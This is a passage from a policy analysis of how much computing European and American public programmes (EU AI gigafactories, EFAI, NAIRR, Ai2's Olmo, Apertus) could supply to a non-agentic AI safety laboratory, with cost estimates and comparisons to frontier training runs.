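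Each centre then divides its machine among many users. The largest machine, JUPITER in the German town of Jülich, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips from the same generation as the H100. A team using all of them for 100 days could perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is four times the usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute and a sixth of Grok 4's total. With 1% of the machine, a team would need about 170 years to match Grok 4's training run.

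A hundred such teams can't fix this by pooling their hours. During training, each chip works out how the network should change to fit its share of the text. The chips then average these corrections over very fast connections and begin the next step from the same updated network. Separate jobs never exchange corrections, so a hundred allocations produce a hundred small models. A team could use a shared machine in several long blocks, because engineers save copies of the network during training and can restart from them. But each block would require thousands of connected chips at once, while other users waited.

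EU governments accept this limit in *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the legal basis for the gigafactories. They describe the most advanced AI factories as suited mainly to mid-range models. They expect the next frontier models to need at least three to four times as many top chips as the most powerful AI factories now have.

EuroHPC is also slow to buy new machines. It opened the tender for LUMI-AI, a €387.8 million supercomputer in Kajaani, in May 2025 and signed the contract on 31 August 2026 (Hart, 2026, *AMD Wins €387.8M Europe AI Supercomputer Deal*). The machine should be running in the second half of 2027, more than two years after the tender opened.

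### Seven sites and €30 billion

On 30 July 2026, the Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories. Stan reports that each would have at least 100,000 leading AI chips and about four times the power of the largest data centre now running in the EU. The whole plan would cost around €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. The bidders include Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the group that owns the Lidl supermarkets, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026).

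The EU has committed only about €1 billion of this so far. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece that quotes the tender documents at length, that money comes from the EU budget that ends in 2027, and member states have to at least match it. Another €4 billion of EU money depends on the next budget, which governments have not yet adopted.

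The regulation caps the EU's contribution at 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and member states must at least match it. If both pay 17%, they cover 34% of the €30 billion, or €10.2 billion, so the headline figure assumes close to the maximum EU contribution at every site. At 17%, the €1 billion now available would support about €5.9 billion of equipment, a fifth of the plan. Spread evenly over seven sites, that would buy roughly 20,000 chips per site, fewer than JUPITER has. The €1 billion could instead cover the EU's full share of one complete site and part of a second. One complete site would be far more useful for a large training run, but six of the seven possible locations would get little or nothing at first, and their governments would object.

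The budget for each site also looks tight. The Commission estimates that a site with 100,000 chips would cost at least €4–5 billion, or €40,000–50,000 per chip. In CFG's plan for a CERN for AI, the chips, connections and buildings came to about €63,000 per chip. At that price, each site would cost €6.3 billion, so bidders may have to raise more private money than the Commission's plan suggests or settle for cheaper chips.

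### How governments act as guaranteed customers

Under the regulation, the EU can support a gigafactory by paying part of the equipment's cost at the start and owning that share of the equipment for at least five years, or by promising to buy an equivalent amount of machine time once the site is running. The tender uses the second method.

Suppose the computing equipment for a site costs €4.5 billion. The EU would promise to buy up to €765 million of computing time, and the member states would at least match that. The operator would still have to raise the whole €4.5 billion before opening, and would also pay for electricity, staff and other running costs. But it could show banks and investors contracts for €1.53 billion of sales, so they should be willing to lend more, or at lower interest.

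This protects taxpayers from paying for a data centre that never opens. But if governments agree a price now and chip rents fall before the site opens, they will pay more than other customers. They will also own no chips when the contract ends.

The operator has to find customers for the other two-thirds. The tender documents call for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model" and for bidders to show evidence of demand, such as letters of intent. Customers can come from outside Europe, including large American cloud companies, which could run their own services on the site exempt from some of its rules on European control. Open Future objects that the companies with enough demand to fill a gigafactory are largely the ones the EU wants to depend on less.

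Supporters of non-agentic AI also have reason to worry that public purchases would help finance more agents, even if every publicly funded user built something else. The AI companies that buy the most computing in 2026 sell agents, so a gigafactory that follows market demand will probably use much of its computing time to train and run them.

But the same business model could suit a guardrail. In the earlier estimate for LawZero, checking one proposed action took about 4.4 seconds on one chip. A billion checks a day would occupy about 51,000 chips, roughly half a gigafactory. No public research allocation would cover that, but a commercial operator could sell the capacity, and fees from the companies running the agents could pay for it.

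### Could a non-agentic project get one large block?

The EU and the member states get machine time in proportion to what they pay. If they pay 34% in total, they get the equivalent of 34,000 chips at a site with 100,000. At the speed of Nvidia's B200 and 40% utilisation, those chips would do about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, or half the compute used to train Grok 4. The EU's share alone, equivalent to 17,000 chips, would provide a quarter of Grok 4's training compute in the same time.

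Governments would do much better if they could use their time in a single block. A third of the machine for a year equals the whole machine for about four months, enough for a run nearly twice the size of Grok 4's. The regulation fixes how much time governments get but leaves the schedule and the conditions of access to later agreements. An operator would resist moving its paying customers off the site for four months, so a government that wants one large run should negotiate the block before it signs, while the operator still needs the government's promise in order to borrow money.

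The rules for allocating the EU's computing time favour many small users. Access is free for public bodies, for companies doing certain EU-funded research, and for small and growing companies working on their own innovations. EuroHPC must reserve some time for EU-funded research projects. Its governing board must also intervene if the shares going to different types of user become badly mismatched with demand, and one very large training run could easily cause such a mismatch.

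The Council of the European Union allows free computing time for European projects that build open frontier models and win an EU-wide competition. This is the most obvious route to a large allocation, but the winners must make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses in Europe. LawZero may not be able to release the Predictor's weights safely, in which case it would qualify only if the organisers accepted access through LawZero's own computers as open.

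A better route may be the board's power to write special access rules for projects it considers strategic for the EU or that concern security. A project to monitor dangerous agents could reasonably fit either category. LawZero might qualify as a user because it plans an office in Berlin and Canada joined part of Horizon Europe in 2024.

Time is a harder problem than eligibility. If the gigafactories take as long as LUMI-AI, their operators will sign contracts in late 2027 and open in late 2028. If frontier training runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4's size in July 2026, they will use close to 2 × 10^28 FLOP by then. A gigafactory full of B200s could do about 4% of that in 100 days. Chips bought in 2028 would be faster, but tripling the speed would raise the figure to only 12%. That would still be more than enough to train a system two years behind the frontier, provided one project gets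 most of the machine.

### The €50 billion investment plan

The Commission is also working on a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which could invest in companies and projects in AI, semiconductors and space connectivity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. Gupta (2026), in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*, puts the fund's size at €50 billion and argues that EU technology programmes tend to meet their targets when the EU buys something or guarantees a market, and to miss them when they rely on private investors, as the new fund would.

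If Gupta is right, the €10 billion of public purchases promised to the gigafactories is more likely to materialize than the €20 billion of private money, and the plan needs both. The fund might cover part of any shortfall in private money by buying shares in the companies that operate the sites.

The equity fund would do little for a nonprofit, because it would buy shares and neither LawZero nor EFAI has any to sell. It could invest in a company that built a product from a nonprofit's discovery, but that company would face the usual commercial pressure to build agents. A laboratory building non-agentic AI needs grants or computing time, and the EU is offering much less than €50 billion of either.

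### EFAI's money and computing

EFAI is much closer to what proponents of a CERN for AI have asked for. Its founding countries are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. The official communiqué, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes an open, nonprofit laboratory for research that takes too long for venture capital and needs too much computing and engineering for a university. Research on Scientist AI fits that description well.

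The founders expect the first stage to provide more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million of seed funding over five years, and the communiqué names Schwarz Digits and the American chip designer AMD among them. The remaining €200 million or more would presumably come from public budgets. The participating countries are also "planning" to give EFAI 100 million GPU-hours a year on public machines for five years. The Commission has promised to speed up approval of EFAI's legal body, a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, which lets several member states run a digital project together. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that work should start in the second quarter of 2027.

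If EFAI receives computing in addition to the €1 billion, it can spend most of its cash on people. At the €500,000 per person that CFG assumed for its CERN for AI, €200 million a year would pay for 400 researchers and engineers. That is a large staff for a new laboratory, and the salary would be far above what most European universities pay, though EFAI can't offer company shares.

The computing is a weaker part of the plan. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so

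100,000,000 GPU-hours ÷ 8,760 = about 11,400 chips running all year

100,000,000 GPU-hours × 1.4 × 10^18 = 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP

The second line uses an H100 at 40% utilisation. At that rate, a year of EFAI's hours would provide 28% of the computing used to train Grok 4. At $2 an hour, the hours are worth $200 million a year, or about €870 million over five years, slightly more than the private partners have committed.

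The table compares this allowance with JUPITER and with one gigafactory. The figures are based on H100-speed chips for EFAI and JUPITER, and B200-speed chips for the gigafactory. The percentages are relative to Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Computing | Chips | FLOP in 100 days | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI's planned hours | 11,400 | 4 × 10^25 (8%) | 1.4 × 10^26 (28%) |
| All of JUPITER | 24,000 | 8 × 10^25 (16%) | 2.9 × 10^26 (59%) |
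| EU's share of one gigafactory (17%) | 17,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 (26%) | 4.8 × 10^26 (95%) |
| EU and member states' share (34%) | 34,000 | 2.6 × 10^26 (52%) | 9.5 × 10^26 (190%) |
| One whole gigafactory | 100,000 | 7.7 × 10^26 (154%) | 2.8 × 10^27 (560%) |

The amount of computation in a GPU-hour depends heavily on the type of chip. With B200s instead of H100s, EFAI's allowance would provide about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP a year. Some of the hours may well come from LUMI-AI, because Finland is a founder of EFAI, AMD is a partner and supplies LUMI-AI's chips, and the machine should open within a few months of EFAI. EFAI's engineers would then have to make their software run well on AMD chips, whereas most AI researchers are used to Nvidia's.

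The countries also have to decide where the hours come from. If all seven gave the same amount, each would supply about 14 million GPU-hours, equivalent to running 1,600 chips for a year. Each share would provide about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Training across several countries would be slow. Germany could instead supply the whole allowance by giving EFAI all of JUPITER for nearly six months, but it would have to turn away hundreds of other scientists.

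EFAI will need most of its hours for experiments. If its final runs take 10–23% of the yearly total, as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, each would get 1.4–3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about the size of GPT-4's run, five years before EFAI's first full year of work. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, the largest in mid-2028 would use about 90 times EFAI's whole yearly allowance.

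A laboratory following two years behind would by then have to repeat a run of Grok 4's size. EFAI can't do that with its own machine hours, but it could if it won time at a gigafactory. As an open European laboratory, it would compete strongly for free access. The EU's share of one site would more than quadruple EFAI's computing, to around 6 × 10^26 FLOP a year. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, a briefing on an earlier plan for a European laboratory, proposed that the gigafactories provide the large machines and the laboratory use them.

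Jakob Uszkoreit, a co-inventor of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, wants to build a European AI with a new team. He estimates that this would cost €50 billion, including data centres that are available quickly, according to *KI-Pionier Uszkoreit will europäische KI bauen* (2026), a German news report. EFAI's €1 billion is 2% of that, but about five times what Canada and Germany have promised LawZero. EFAI's computing hours for a single year exceed the total LawZero could rent with half of its government money.

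### Is either programme meant to be safe or non-agentic?

Neither programme requires non-agentic AI. Article 12b of the gigafactory regulation, which sets out how EuroHPC chooses sites and allocates computing time, includes the "security and trustworthiness" of a site's service among the selection criteria. This criterion concerns whether customers can rely on the data centre. The selection criteria don't cover what customers train there or whether the resulting models are safe. General EU AI law still applies to those models, but it doesn't favour predictors over agents.

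EFAI's communiqué opens with its aims, which are to keep AI talent in Europe, practise open science, strengthen technological sovereignty and create new companies. Safety is not among them. The heading "Beyond Large Language Models" suggests that EFAI will look for new neural network designs, but these need not be any safer, since a developer can train almost any design to pursue goals.

An earlier plan gives a better idea of where EFAI may be heading. In February 2026, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described a planned nonprofit called the European Frontier AI initiative. Its early priorities included reinforcement learning, agentic AI, physical AI (such as robots) and world models, which predict how a situation will develop. It also aimed to create new companies. This looks very much like EFAI under a slightly different name,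 although the founders may have changed the priorities since February.

World models are the closest item on that list to Scientist AI, because they make predictions. But developers often build them so that a robot or another agent can test its plans before acting, and train the agent by reinforcement learning inside the model. Bengio wants to avoid using rewards this way. If EFAI keeps the February list, it will be a publicly supported laboratory developing agents.

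CFG was more hopeful. In its briefing, it quotes the planners' wish for models that are "more reliable" and better aligned with European values, and recommends a mission built around interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its answers), robustness and human control. CFG also argues that a nonprofit can try unusual methods because it is under less pressure to release products. That argument is plausible and applies to Scientist AI at least as well as to anything on Bertuzzi's list. But the laboratory will face some commercial pressure even without shareholders, because EFAI's founders also want startups, and Schwarz Digits and AMD have products to sell.

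EFAI could afford a non-agentic programme. A fifth of the laboratory's resources would give the programme about €40 million and 20 million GPU-hours a year. Over three years, those hours would provide 8 × 10^25 FLOP, close to what LawZero could rent with half of its C$300 million. The programme and LawZero could test each other's guardrails. Germany is funding LawZero and helped to found EFAI, so its ministers could ask for such a programme before the laboratory opens in 2027.

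## Olmo and the NAIRR: American public research on donated computing

EFAI's founders plan to get it time on computers that European governments pay for. In the United States, companies donate part of the computing for public AI research. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers free time on federal supercomputers, along with chips, cloud credits and models from companies such as Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit, develops the Olmo language models with federal money and support from Nvidia. Both operate far below frontier scale. Ai2's whole Olmo 3 project, including experiments, used about 2% as much computing as Grok 4's training run.

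### What the NAIRR pilot offered

The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024. Antypas's *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (2025) lists 26 contributing companies and nonprofits, including AMD, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Their gifts include hardware, cloud credits, software, open models and API access to closed models, according to Antypas's earlier presentation, *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (2024). API access lets researchers send questions to a model but not inspect or change it.

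Researchers apply with a proposal of up to three pages. If reviewers approve it, a committee matches the project to a machine, and the researchers have 12 months to use their computing time. They must share their results openly. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) gives examples of good applications. One team asks for 50,000 GPU-hours on a Purdue University machine and 25,000 hours on Intel chips, and another asks for $16,000 of credit for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

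NSF counts donated resources by project, which is a poor measure of their share of the capacity. By the end of March 2025, 266 projects had resources from federal agencies and 172 had resources from industry, with some projects in both groups. Industry therefore supplied 39% of these awards, but $16,000 of OpenAI credit counts the same as months on a large cluster. Antypas says the largest computing awards involved industry and the Department of Energy.

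One donation has a known size, a million H100-hours pledged by the cloud company Voltage Park (NSF). Renting that much time at $2 an hour would cost $2 million. The federal machines in Michael and Middelkoop's guide have 1,360 H100s in total. They would supply 11.9 million hours a year if they ran constantly for the NAIRR alone, but they also have other users.

Researchers requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours in the pilot's first year, according to *One Year In*, a post by OpenMined, one of the nonprofit partners. All the federal H100s together could supply only about an eighth of those hours. By April 2025, NSF had approved 350 of more than 600 requests.

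The pilot's capacity also shrank early on. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that the first six federal resources equalled about 5,000 H100s. Nearly 88% of that capacity was in one supercomputer, Summit, which was due to retire that October. At full speed, the time AI projects had received on the six resources would have provided about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4.

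### Legal status and budget in late 2026

As of June 2025, Congress had not fully authorised or funded the NAIRR, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025). Government Executive (2026) reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF kept it running and is now making it a permanent part of its research infrastructure. By September it had served about 900 research teams and educators. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill this year to establish the NAIRR in law, but the government technology site MeriTalk reported in September that the NAIRR still had no permanent status.

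That month, NSF set up an operations centre at the San Diego Supercomputer Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the award at $35 million over five years. The award pays for a web portal, user support, training and coordination between the providers. Bruch does not list buying chips among these tasks, so the computing still has to come from other federal budgets and from donors.

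Those federal budgets are small by the standards of frontier AI. NSF's office for research computing spent $249 million in fiscal 2025 on about 380 awards (NSF, 2026), roughly a third of what it would cost to rent the computing for one training run the size of Grok 4's. A separate account funds a $457 million supercomputing facility in Texas, which should open in fiscal 2027. NSF's current award for ACCESS, the programme that allocates time on its national machines, ends that same year. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of the computing time on these machines between 2014 and 2023 went to the universities that do the most research. More chips alone would not help the smaller colleges that the NAIRR is also meant to serve.

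### The $152 million award to Ai2

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up Ai2 in 2014. In August 2025, Ai2 (2025) announced $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia for Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), a five-year project to build open models for American scientists. "Multimodal" means the models handle images and video as well as text. The award also supports teams at four universities. Supermicro supplies the servers, and Cirrascale, a cloud company, runs them.

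CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models* describes Nvidia's half as technology, resources and expertise. Such a gift costs a chipmaker much less than its stated value. Nvidia keeps roughly three-quarters of its revenue after production costs, so hardware priced at $77 million would cost around $19 million to make.

The cluster opened in May 2026 with Nvidia's B300 chips. Ai2 did not say how many, but the budget limits the number. If Ai2 spent the whole $152 million renting B300s at the Missouri lease's rate of $3.94 an hour, it would get about 39 million chip-hours, or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP over five years, a quarter of the computing used in Grok 4's training run.

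OMAI is not limited to non-agentic AI. *Open by design* (2026) says Ai2 is continuing to invest in models that plan, use tools and act autonomously. The institute's releases in late November included agents for scientific and web research (Ai2). NSF asked for open models that help scientists, and agents can do that too, so a funder who wants only predictors has to put that in the agreement.

### What Olmo 3 took to build

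Ai2 released Olmo 3, its flagship language model family, in November 2025, in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of the computing used to develop it. Ai2 used 8.34 million H100-hours, with 1.49 million for the final runs and 6.85 million for experiments, failed runs and other development. The final runs took 18% of the total, within the 10–23% range that Denain and Wu found at three companies. Ai2 also used 4.9 million GPU-hours on AMD chips in Frontier, a federal supercomputer, to generate artificial training data.

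The table compares the computing used for Olmo 3 with other amounts of computing, priced at $2 per H100-hour. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

| Computing | H100-hours (million) | Rent ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| The 10-billion-parameter model Bengio wants to start with, final run | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| Voltage Park's gift to the NAIRR | 1 | 2 |
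| Olmo 3 32B, pretraining | 1.05 | 2.1 |
| Olmo 3, all final runs | 1.49 | 3 |
| Olmo 3, with development | 8.34 | 17 |
| All federal H100s in the NAIRR guide, one year | 11.9 | 24 |
| A run the size of Grok 4's | 360 | 720 |

Morrison and colleagues' figures also help in estimating how much computing a non-agentic project could save by leaving out reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, this stage and a smaller one before it took about 97,000 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what the underlying model took. But development took more than 90% of the computing for reinforcement learning, so with development included, the stage probably took over a million GPU-hours. Leaving it out would have saved very roughly a seventh of the project's total computing.

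### How Olmo scores

Ai2 calls Olmo "fully open" because it publishes the training data, the code and copies of the model from different points in training, as well as the finished weights. Few capable models meet that standard. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an updated version, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, as the best fully open model of its size.

How Olmo 3.1 compares with other models depends on the subject. In Ai2's tests, it scored about 78% on a 2025 mathematics competition, while Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored about 71%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Olmo scored about 58% and Qwen about 67%. Google reported about 92% on GPQA for Gemini 3 Pro, which it released two days before Olmo 3. The developers may have used different subsets of the questions, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

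Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached about 59% in June 2024, so on this one test Olmo was around a year and a half behind. That is within the second goal's two years, and Olmo used about $17 million of H100 time. But a small model can do well on a reasoning test and still know much less than a large one, and Ai2 benefited from training Olmo partly on text from other developers' models. When Nathan Lambert, who led much of Olmo's later training, left Ai2 in 2026, he described Olmo in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* as far from the frontier even among models of similar size. He also thinks that fully open methods for the later stages of training are falling further behind.

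Ai2's newest language models are smaller. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presents five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, for researchers with modest computing resources. Ai2 is also preparing software for larger models, but the tests in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) ran on 32 B300 GPUs.

Olmo could still be useful to LawZero if it wants to compare a Predictor with an ordinary model trained on the same text. Ai2 has already trained the ordinary model, using about 250,000 GPU-hours, and published the training data. LawZero could sort that data and train a 7-billion-parameter Predictor on it. An American university partner might get the computing time from the NAIRR, since its priorities include interpretability, security and trust.

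Ai2's leaders doubt that a nonprofit should try to go much further. Ali Farhadi, its chief executive, left in early 2026 to work on very large models. Bill Hilf, the board's chair, told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board has to consider whether keeping pace is the best use of donations. The Decoder reports that Microsoft then hired Farhadi for its superintelligence team, along with Hanna Hajishirzi, who led Olmo and was an OMAI co-investigator. Noah Smith, OMAI's principal investigator, was still leading the project when Ai2 opened the new cluster in May 2026.

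### How donated computing can create dependence

A laboratory usually becomes dependent on a donor gradually. It receives free credits from one cloud company and moves its data there. Its engineers learn that company's tools, and its managers plan next year's research around chips they don't pay for. When the gift ends, the laboratory has to find money for the same chips, move everything to another provider or drop the research.

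NAIRR projects do face such interruptions. They have a 12-month limit, and Michael and Middelkoop's guide from September 2025 lists the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause", which left IBM, Microsoft and Voltage Park. The guide gives no reason for the pause and mentions no project that failed because of it, though one could. Voltage Park's million hours would nearly cover the pretraining of Olmo 3 32B but only 12% of the project's H100 time, so a team that relied on that gift alone would run out of computing time during its experiments.

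Software makes it harder to leave Nvidia. Most AI researchers write code for its chips using CUDA, the company's programming system. Common tools also run on AMD chips, but engineers have to rewrite and retest the parts they tuned for speed, especially the code that moves data between thousands of chips. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on Nvidia chips and is now tuning its training software on Nvidia's B300s, but it generated data on AMD chips. Generating text is easier to move than training, because each chip can work mostly on its own. The federal machines add to the dependence on Nvidia, since most of their AI chips are Nvidia's.

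The clearest documented problem is the size of the machines. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 32B on 1,024 connected H100s over about 56 days. The largest H100 machine in the NAIRR guide, Vista in Texas, has 608. Vista would need 72 days for the pretraining alone, even with no other users. Antypas concluded after the first year that the largest projects might need consortia of researchers. A group that can't get one large block of time will usually start from a company's open-weight model, which for Scientist AI means losing the mathematical guarantee.

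Donors can also influence which research happens. Each provider has a representative on the committee that matches NAIRR projects to machines, although the committee meets after reviewers have chosen the projects. In a newer scheme, Deep Partnerships, companies collaborate closely on selected projects, and the topics and deadlines vary by company. Google's charity is paying for a new climate model at Ai2 (Ai2, 2026). This is ordinary philanthropy, and a climate model is a good non-agentic use of the money, but a company that sells agents has little reason to donate chips for research on replacing them. There is no public evidence that a donor has blocked a NAIRR project because of its subject.

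The fear that researchers will avoid criticising their donors is plausible but the hardest to test, because unwritten papers leave no record. Applicants who want only federal machines can ask the NAIRR to hide their proposals from its private partners. This option suggests that some applicants have reasons for concern, though they may only want to protect unpublished ideas. In a well-known 2017 case involving donated money rather than computing, the Washington think tank New America parted with a team that studied monopolies. The team's leader had recently praised a European fine against Google, one of the think tank's donors. New America denied that Google had influenced the decision.

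There is also some evidence against the fear. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that used NAIRR computing to show how attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code. NSF chose the project for its anniversary report even though several NAIRR donors sell such assistants.

### Is buying chips any safer?

Defenders of donated computing point out that public buyers depend on Nvidia too. CFG's plan for a CERN for AI would spend about 40% of its budget on Nvidia's superchips, and Germany's JUPITER runs on Nvidia chips. A government that buys chips still has to accept Nvidia's prices, delivery dates and software. Their argument is fair on software, but a buyer keeps its chips for years whatever Nvidia thinks of its research, while a donor of cloud credits can decide each year whether to renew. Ai2's cluster falls between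 the two, because Nvidia can't easily withdraw hardware it has delivered, but Ai2 will need new chips in about four years and may hope that Nvidia gives again.

A gift with no conditions arguably leaves the recipient freer to choose its research than a government grant does. NSF's money for Ai2, for example, comes with a national agenda of American leadership in open models. But a recipient that hopes for a second gift still has a reason to please the donor. Outsiders can't judge how strong that reason is without seeing the agreement, and LawZero did not disclose the terms of Nvidia's gift.

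The strongest reply is that Nvidia gains from having more customers of every kind. Students who learn on its chips will probably buy them later, and a successful public laboratory would be another large buyer. Companies that sell agents, such as OpenAI, have a much more direct conflict of interest than Nvidia because they lose sales if a non-agentic system replaces some agents. Nvidia doesn't lose those sales, and it might sell more chips, because Scientist AI's more careful answers and a capable guardrail would both need a lot of extra computing. Its interests conflict with safety research mainly where the research supports limits on computing, such as export controls or caps on the size of training runs.

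### Terms that would make a gift safe to build on

The most useful term is a fixed commitment that lasts as long as the research. Twelve months is long enough for a training run but too short for a programme in which more than 80% of the computing goes on development. A laboratory should ask for three to five years, with at least a year's notice before any change, though owning the chips is better still. The agreement should also guarantee a block of connected chips on stated dates, because a million hours of computing split into small pieces can't train one large model. Another Olmo 3 would need a block of about 1,000 H100s for two months.

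The laboratory can limit its dependence on one vendor's software by keeping its code working on a second type of chip and testing it there regularly. This takes engineers' time, so the gift should include some cash that the laboratory can spend with any supplier.

To protect the research agenda, the agreement should give the donor no say over topics, staff or publication, and no right to see results early. If several laboratories share the gift, an independent committee should divide it, and the donor should learn only what hardware each project needs. If a laboratory builds guardrails, the agreement should also bar the donor from reading its data or model weights, since a company that sells agents could use them to find the guardrails' weak points. Publishing the whole agreement would let outsiders check these terms.

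A public funder could also promise to pay for the remaining computing hours if the donor withdrew. For a project like Olmo 3, that would cost at most about $17 million, which NSF could afford. For a laboratory that made a training run the size of Grok 4's, the funder would have to guarantee $3 billion to $7.5 billion of computing. A government willing to risk that much could buy the computing without a donor.

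## Apertus, DeepSeek and whether cheaper methods shrink the budget

In 2025, Switzerland trained a language model called Apertus on a public supercomputer. The final run would have cost about $12 million on rented chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, put the final run of a much stronger model at $5.6 million. A run the size of Grok 4's costs $720 million. Better methods cut the cost of training any given capability, probably at least threefold a year. They do much less to help a project with an ordinary science budget catch the leading companies, which use the same methods and have far more money.

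### What Apertus took to train

ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Like Olmo, it is fully open. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Apertus* that training the larger model on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a third of the usual estimate for GPT-4 and just over 1% of Grok 4's total.

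The main run used around 6 million GPU-hours on Nvidia GH200s, which are about as fast as H100s. This figure leaves out crashes, downtime and a slow start. At full speed, 4,096 of the chips would process 15 trillion tokens in 59 days, but the team considers 90 days realistic. That would take 8.8 million GPU-hours, so a similar run would need about $18 million rather than the $12 million that 6 million GPU-hours would cost. The electricity alone cost more than a million Swiss francs, according to *Compliant by design*, an article from SATW, the Swiss academy of engineering. More than 100 scientists worked on the model, and no published total includes their pay.

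Many of the difficulties came from using a shared scientific machine. Alps, the CSCS supercomputer, has 10,752 GH200 chips and also runs climate and weather models. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong. When researchers checked the crawling rules of huge numbers of websites, internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack and could have cut off the whole centre. The hard disks could not feed data to the chips steadily, so engineers moved the training text to flash storage. Jobs on Alps were limited to 48 hours, so each one saved its progress and queued the next one. CSCS solved these problems within a few months, and a second project there should go more smoothly.

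The 70-billion-parameter Apertus scored 69.6% on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, while two open-weight models of about the same size, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, scored 87.5% and 86.6%. Apertus was strongest in languages other than English, and its base version beat every model in the comparison on XCOPA, a multilingual test of common sense. Artificialy, a Swiss firm that uses Apertus, estimated that the model was about two years behind the best American models when it launched (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). The lag on MMLU was longer, since OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4 two and a half years before Apertus launched.

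Some of this was deliberate. The training text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English. The team also left out every website whose owner had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even when older copies were available. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which built one of its own models on Apertus, told Ibrahim that full openness rules out some data and that performance suffers. Any public laboratory will face a similar problem, because a government can hardly justify training a model on pirated books.

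Apertus 1.5 followed in July 2026. The team continued training the old models, with 2 trillion more tokens for the larger one and 4 trillion for the smaller (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). By the usual formula, the larger model's extra training took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, an eighth of the compute used in its original run. The team added images, audio and an optional reasoning mode, and improved nearly every score. Xu and colleagues still write that fully open models trail open-weight ones. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in the CSCS announcement (2026) that Apertus is not about competing with frontier models.

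The successor also supports tool use better, and CSCS offers it to Swiss academics for building agents. A public model can therefore become more agentic without pressure from investors. Version 2.0 should come in 2027 if the project keeps its share of Alps. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, acknowledged to Ibrahim that the allocation of public computing is debated.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

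DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the following costs in H800 GPU-hours, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

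These numbers are plausible, though some people doubted them. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas to the sizes of V3 and its training text and predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours, within about 10% of DeepSeek's figure.

The $5.6 million was the cost of renting chips for one successful run, but it was misread as the cost of developing the model. It leaves out earlier research, failed experiments, staff, data and the purchase of the chips, as well as the cost of R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous a month later. If V3's final run took the same share of R&D computing as the final runs that Denain and Wu studied, the total R&D computing for V3 cost $25 million to $58 million. That is still very little by American standards. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, which is 11 times as many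 as DeepSeek used for V3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) judges Llama 3.1 405B comparable to V3 or worse.

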